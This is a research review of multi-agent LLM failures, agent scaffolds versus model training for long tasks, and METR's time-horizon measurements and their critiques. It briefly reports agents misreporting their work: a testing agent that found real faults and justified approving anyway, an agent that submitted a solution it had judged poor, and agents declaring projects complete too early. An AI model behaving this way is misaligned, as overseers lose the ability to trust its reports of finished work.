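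Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had noticed that teams of agents often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators reading the records, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports each group's share from an early version of their paper: 42% of the failures came from how developers had specified the task and the agents' roles, 37% arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another had told it, and 21% came from missing or inadequate checks of the result.

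*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because even an organisation of capable individuals can fail if its structure is bad. The evidence for this is limited, because the systems ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer ones have since replaced. A single agent can also misread its task or skip a check, so only the failures between agents clearly come from working as a team.

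The researchers later released a larger set of annotated records, which *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) used to estimate how often a handover fails. About one brief in sixteen led to work that missed its purpose. If briefs fail independently, a project with ten of them has a 47% chance that at least one goes wrong. Splitting a task therefore adds a chain of handovers with its own error rate. The estimate comes largely from one system, and it may be too high because a failing team sends more messages.

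Reports back to the lead agent also lose information. In records of research agents, when a search returned a single result, the agent's next message mentioned it only 57% of the time. Some of those results were probably useless, so this figure overstates the loss. But splitting keeps clutter and mistakes out of the lead agent's context. If 10,000 findings go to a hundred helpers, the lead agent reads a hundred summaries. This should reduce long-context degradation and self-conditioning, although Rong He derived the benefit from a model and did not test it experimentally.

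Discussion among agents creates another problem, because voting works best when the voters make their mistakes independently. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies the theory of error-correcting codes to groups of agents, but leaves out general debate because an agent's message can be persuasive and confident but wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case from a forecasting experiment in which agents criticised one another's estimates and a correct minority gave way to the majority. In another case, agents working in sequence passed along evidence none of them had checked, and the last one made a confident forecast.

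Advice from a stronger model doesn't always help either. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) examined failed runs in which agents could consult one. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, many agents ignored the advice when the scaffold chose its timing, and agents still commonly failed to check the result.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of single agents and teams. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the scaffold joined their outputs. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned and combined the work. In decentralised teams, agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams had a lead agent but also let the other agents exchange messages.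 Single agents and teams had the same tools and total computing budget.

The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
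| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all six benchmarks. They gained most on tasks that divide into independent parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The lead agent then combined their findings.

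Teams fell furthest behind single agents in PlanCraft, where each action depends on the one before. To make a wall out of diorite (a kind of stone), a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, since looking up a recipe takes one action and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages about those jobs left less of the fixed budget for crafting. Teams used 58% to 515% more tokens than single agents for comparable performance.

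Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The results in the table fit this rule only loosely. Most teams did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where it scored below 45%, and the best team beat it on WorkBench, where it scored well above 45%. Their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in scores on data it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench results are also imprecise, because each combination of AI model and team attempted only 20 problems.

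The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The poor results of independent teams are not evidence against voting, because the scaffold joined their answers without comparing them.

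A team may also be worthwhile for very large searches, because a single agent has to reread a growing record as it works. Rong He estimates that a lead agent with helpers delivers more than a single agent for the same number of tokens only above about 400 findings. That threshold is uncertain, since it shifts by hundreds of findings depending on the assumptions about cost and failed briefs. Most jobs are far smaller. In more than 7,000 sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the median number of tool results was 22 for one and 40 for the other, and only 7.8% of sessions used a helper. Those sessions usually started the helper near the beginning, and agents were no more likely to delegate as their context filled.

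## Whether better models or better scaffolds made longer tasks possible

Adding agents helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but by 2026 agents were finishing software projects that would take a person weeks. One explanation is that developers had trained models to act over many steps, so a loop much like AutoGPT's worked once it used a better model. The other is that scaffolds had improved and could now save progress, test the work and catch failures that would have ended a run in 2023.

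### Training on multi-step tasks

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts at a task. For an agent, a typical version works like this:

1. The model attempts a task several times with real tools, for example fixing a bug in a program.
2. An external check, such as a test suite, gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Training makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.
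4. The updated model makes new attempts.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

Reinforcement learning can teach recovery because the model trains on attempts that contain its own mistakes. Suppose an agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, reads the error message, lists the directory, finds the right file and ends with working code. Training makes it more likely to list the directory after such an error. An agent that repeats the failed command until its budget runs out gets no reward. Imitating experts gives little practice at recovery, since an expert would rarely try the wrong file name. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to repeat its first answer, but the model got no feedback on whether that answer was wrong. By contrast, an agent usually gets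 error messages and test results.

But a single reward at the end of a run doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The successful run in this example also included the wrong file name, and training reinforces that mistake too unless it appears more often in failed runs. Chen and colleagues describe this problem, known as credit assignment, as central to training for long tasks. Some methods assign credit to segments of a run. Others train a second model to score every step, which required 800,000 human labels in one well-known study of mathematical reasoning.

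Long tasks also produce few rewards. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot repair its errors completes a 200-step task about once in 28,000 attempts. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score, so training cannot favour one over another. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can already finish occasionally, and they can train it on longer ones as it improves.

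Brown (2025) argued in *Training Agentic Reasoners* that reliable tool use requires both a good loop and training that rewards the right behaviour. In an earlier talk, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, he credited the success of two early thinking models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to reinforcement learning, which he noted doesn't depend on people preparing examples by hand.

### Failed runs of GPT-4 and o1

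If training taught models to recover from mistakes, newer models should fail in different ways. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted random samples of failed runs by cause. The GPT-4 version they studied dates from November 2023.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
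| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repetition, the typical failure of the 2023 programs, fell from 39% of failures to 6%. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer without checking it. This may be partly because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder.

The comparison changes both the model and the scaffold. GPT-4 ran in Modular, a simple loop in which the model issues one command at a time. METR ran o1 in Triframe, where the model proposes six commands and scores each twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average score. A command that had just failed would probably score badly, so Triframe may have prevented some of the repetition.

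Better evidence comes from models that shared a scaffold. In the Modular scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo put a misplaced backslash into a Python file and never managed to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also in Modular, added code in the wrong place and botched several edits, but eventually rewrote the whole file correctly. These are only two runs, but Kwa and colleagues saw recovery from errors improve starting with GPT-4o. GPT-4o also ran in Modular, so the scaffold can't explain that improvement.

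### How scaffolds preserve the state of the work

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the choice of model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold determines how soon the model sees an error message and whether it can go back to an earlier version of its work.

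In their survey of 1,547 papers, Chen and colleagues go further and say that success on long tasks depends increasingly on the scaffold and less on the model. They see the mix of papers as consistent with this, since the largest group, 584 papers, is about running agents and recovering from failures, while 130 are about reinforcement learning. But these counts measure what researchers chose to work on, and the survey lists how to divide credit between model and scaffold as an open problem.

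Anthropic's scaffold of November 2025 is a good example of what the newer programs add. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), it was a response to agents that lost their memory between sessions and then left features unfinished, repeated work or declared a project complete too early. The scaffold, which AI Engineer (2026) also describes, divides the work between two kinds of session:

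1. An initialiser agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also creates a progress file, a setup script and a Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the code.
2. A coding agent works on one feature, tests it in a browser as a user would, and leaves the code in working order.
3. The next session starts with an empty context and takes up the work from the files.

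The saved versions act as checkpoints, and the notes replace a history that would no longer fit in the context window. A scaffold can also use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary while the same agent carries on. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work early as its context filled up, and that compaction did not stop this. Starting a fresh agent with a written handover solved the problem, as long as the handover contained everything the next agent needed.

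Compaction can also discard a detail that matters later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a scaffold that keeps a complete log of events outside the context window. The agent can reread any part of the log, and if the scaffold crashes, a new copy resumes from the last event.

The March post also describes a separate agent that tested the work. Before any coding began, the building agent and the testing agent agreed on criteria for finished work, including 27 for one part of a video game maker. The testing agent then clicked through the running program and reported bugs. Without this scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a game maker whose characters didn't respond to the controls. With it, the game was playable, though the run cost over 20 times as much. The comparison used only one run of each kind, and the engineer who built the scaffold judged the results. He also had to correct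 the testing agent's instructions several times, because it would find real faults and then justify approving the work anyway.

Each of these parts had made up for a particular weakness in a model, and several soon became unnecessary as models improved. Opus 4.5 largely stopped ending its work early, so the engineer dropped the fresh sessions. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into single features, and the building agent worked coherently for more than two hours. The testing agent still found missing functions in the harder parts of a music program, but it added little on work that the model could already do reliably.

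### A compiler written over two weeks

One of the best-documented long projects of 2026 used a very simple scaffold. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile a working Linux kernel for three types of processor.

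The loop was a few lines long. It started Claude with a fixed prompt, waited for the session to end and then started another. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so that no other agent would take it, and no lead agent assigned the work. Agents also kept notes on their progress and failed approaches for later sessions.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because faulty tests would lead the agents to solve the wrong problem. He had the tests print only a few lines to avoid filling the agents' context. He also offered a quick version that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, since agents would otherwise spend hours on testing. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks on every change.

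Compiling Linux caused a different problem. It was a single large task, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault was probably in how the agents' compiler handled those files, so different agents could look for bugs in different files. Few projects have a correct version to compare against.

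The project used 2 billion input tokens, far too many for one context window, so it needed some way to carry work from session to session, but that alone was not enough. When Carlini gave earlier models the same project, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. This comparison is informal, and better tests may account for some of the progress.

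The finished compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the code it produced ran slower than code GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, was generally impressed.

### One model in several scaffolds

METR (2026) tested whether a sophisticated scaffold greatly extends what a given model can do, as it should if scaffolds were the main cause of progress. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are products that Anthropic and OpenAI have adapted to their own models.

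Neither product gave a significant improvement. When METR randomly resampled the results to see how far they depended on chance, Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. METR had also seen no major gains in earlier tests with other models.

Codex and Claude Code may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, even though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

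Other tests have found that the scaffold has a large effect. Zhang and colleagues cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, where Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. They also tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold could not retry failed commands or shorten the context. The improved one could do both, and the full one added self-checks, loop detection and the ability to return to earlier states.

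| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. But the researchers had chosen models that were close together on a public leaderboard, so the differences between models were bound to be small. The experiment shows that a full scaffold beats a minimal one, but it can't show whether scaffolds or models contributed more to progress since 2023, because the models of 2023 and 2026 differ much more than the models tested.

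*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds and five models. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions varied the most between scaffolds, by 28 points after he excluded runs affected by a software fault. The scaffolds that planned in advance recovered from errors more often on those questions. However, ReAct, the simplest scaffold, also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

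Adding to a scaffold can also make results worse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that a scaffold with added memory helped none of ten models on long tasks and hurt six. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports better results from its own scaffold, mostly on tasks where the difficulty was keeping a long run on track. The gains were smaller where success depended on one skill, such as visual perception or designing an algorithm.

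### Several models in one scaffold

Newer models have raised scores substantially without a new scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results for software problems. With one version of the SWE-agent scaffold, the score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. With mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler scaffold, it rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5.

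METR's results support the same conclusion for longer tasks. METR has used general scaffolds throughout, most of them simple loops. METR researcher Becker (2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3 Opus at about 4 minutes, and METR estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. If elaborate scaffolds add as little as METR's tests suggest, most of this roughly fortyfold increase must have come from the models.

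*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied both models and scaffolds on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. When seven models ran in Claude Code, the best and worst average scores differed by 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the models also ran in OpenCode, an open scaffold, and in their makers' own scaffolds. Compared with Claude Code, the other scaffolds raised Kimi K2.7 Code's average by up to 0.055 and GPT-5.5's by up to 0.019, but the ranking of the three models stayed the same. However, *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which model rankings reversed from one scaffold to another.

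In Li and colleagues' tests, the scaffold mainly affected consistency. The score of a model's best run out of three differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, so a model could usually reach a similar result with any of them, but did so more often with some than with others. All three scaffolds were mature products, so a poor one would probably have hurt results more.

The researchers also had a model rewrite the scaffold's instructions over four rounds. The rewritten instructions raised another model's average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used for the rewriting and by 0.06 on similar tasks, with no clear gain on other kinds of task. One new instruction was to restore the best version before finishing.

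Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests much larger projects. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 scored 56% overall, according to The Decoder, and Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The models may have seen some of the original programs in training, but they also rebuilt several that showed no sign of this.

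### Dividing the credit

The step-horizon formula shows why it is hard to divide the credit between models and scaffolds. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate per step from 2% to 1%, and a better scaffold catches and repairs half of the errors. Either one alone raises the 50% step horizon from 34 steps to 69, and together they raise it to 138. Each doubles the horizon, so neither deserves more of the credit. Either improvement adds 35 steps on its own, but 69 if the other is already in place.

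Models and scaffolds also develop together. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, though they can't tell from their data whether it does. They analysed results for 18 models and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given cost than models did. In some cases, a specialised scaffold was as accurate for about a hundredth of the price. But they compared most scaffolds with one general-purpose program, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how good that program was. Holding cost constant may also hide part of the advantage of better models, which often cost more to run.

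### Older models in newer scaffolds

The most direct test of the scaffold explanation would be to run an old model in a modern scaffold. The closest measurements come from short software repairs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of problems in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, another scaffold. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% when researchers put little effort into getting the best out of it and 62.2% when they put in a lot. That gain is large, but the higher score is still below the 73.2% that Opus 4 reached in SWE-agent.

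Gundlach and colleagues say their data can't show how much scaffolds have improved over time, and no one seems to have published a test of the original GPT-4 on a long project in a scaffold from 2026. Saved versions and better tests would probably help GPT-4. But its 8,000-token window would leave little room for instructions, notes and test results, and it often repeated a failed command even when the error message was already in its prompt.

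## How task length is measured and how fast it has grown

Claims about how quickly agents have progressed to longer tasks rely mostly on METR's time horizon, which measures both GPT-4's small tasks and the software projects of 2026 by how long they take people.

### From timed experts to a time horizon

For the first version, published in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56. One of the longer tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster, takes eight hours. A program scores every task.

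METR gets from these tasks to a time horizon as follows:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper), and each run counts as a success or a failure.
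3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
5. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

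People made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. On the two sets of longer tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic curve. If *P* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, its equation is

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β* (ln *h* − ln *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and *P* is 50%. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

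For example, METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (quoted in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong; tdo, 2025). An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so *β* = ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds of success by about 43%. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 94% chance of success on a five-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task.

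### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can run. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have fewer things to look up. The two weeks that Carlini's agents spent on their compiler are therefore not a time horizon, because they measure how long the agents ran.

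An eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour workday. The people METR times are new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would be faster. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

METR does not add separate short tasks together into a long one. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers, but this was not a long task by METR's rule because several people could have split the list.

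A model with a 50% horizon of a given length succeeds on about half of its attempts at tasks of that length, but it may succeed every time on some of those tasks and fail every time on others. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, all the runs ended the same way. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and each model's chance of success had depended only on the task's length.

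### Growth from 2019 to mid-2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
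| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

METR has revised its task set and calculations over time, so small differences between rows mean little. The confidence intervals for recent models are also very wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

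Growth showed early signs of speeding up. On the first set of tasks, the doubling time for models from 2024 alone was 143 days. But this estimate was based on few models, and the test had few tasks left that were hard enough. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind the original results had taken people eight hours or less.

In January 2026, METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks that added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. On this set, the doubling time for models since 2024 is about four months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold for one that doubles every seven months.

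In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. Opus 4.6 came out the next month, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the exact number literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

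By then the new set also had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

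### The update of November 2026

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

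### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The most serious technical problem before that update was the shortage of very long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, which leaves little data to constrain the curve for a model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks.

With so little data on long tasks, failures on very easy tasks can change the result for hard ones. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve flattens and reaches 50% at a greater length. METR (2026) demonstrated this in March by altering the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered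 the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the set is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where success rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

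The human times are uncertain too. METR calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. These errors probably inflate the longest horizons, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. One correction lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The longer tasks in the November update may have the same problem, since Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates.

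METR found that most of these changes would lower recent 50% horizons but leave them within the published confidence intervals. METR's method ignores failed human attempts, even though a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis from late November, took those failures into account and found time horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

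The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, as expected if the errors affect all models alike. The doubling time depends only on the ratios between older and newer models' horizons, and those ratios are still correct if every horizon is 2.3 times too long. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon.

One possible error could also change the doubling time. If METR's stronger professionals tended to do the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical expert would need. The newest models' true horizons would then be longer than reported, and the doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

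### Whether a doubling always means the same amount of progress

Some doublings of task length may be harder to achieve than others, even though they all look the same size on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's data. METR fits its curve on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, using the same shape for every model.

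The line was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for an agent than one of a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curves also outperformed the standard method at predicting results on tasks not used in the fitting, by all 12 of the researchers' measures.

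This mostly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, and the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are inexact. But the researchers see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it flattens again, horizons could rise sharply with little real progress, and if it steepens, progress could appear to have stalled.

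Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so they can't settle whether progress is speeding up. This objection applies less to time horizons, because an hour of expert work means something outside the test. But it still applies when time horizons are used to measure how fast ability is growing. In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, for example, task length and difficulty don't increase together.

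### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, have clear goals and need no colleagues. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that most projects that take people months require collaboration, and that none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or completely alone.

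Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters by scoring their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the set, with no sign of a plateau in either. A program could score even the messiest tasks, so this is only modest evidence about ordinary work.

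Another check used real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to make these changes, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon would therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that the gap is even larger in actual workplaces.

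The time people take on a task also does not predict its difficulty for AI in every field. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR applied its method to questions about videos, it found only a weak relationship between how long people took and whether AI succeeded.

### Extending the trend

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon instead doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach 167 hours around May 2027.

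The existing data can't show which kind of growth curve to extend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the results from Time Horizon 1.1. They matched the data equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR defends its exponential trend by pointing out that it fitted the results for models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which rises to infinity at a certain date). METR also sees no evidence of a slowdown, but it accepts that there is a good argument for faster growth eventually, since an AI that could do anything a person can would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks.

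### What each doubling implies for the error rate

The step-horizon formula can translate these horizons into error rates, with a human-minute (a minute that the work would take an expert) as the step. If the chance of a fatal error is *q* in every human-minute and the 50% horizon is *h* minutes, then

*q* ≈ 0.693 / *h*

The approximation is poor for very short horizons, so the table uses the exact equation, (1 − *q*)ʰ = 0.5.

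| Model | 50% time horizon | Implied chance of a fatal error per human-minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 0.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 0.10% |

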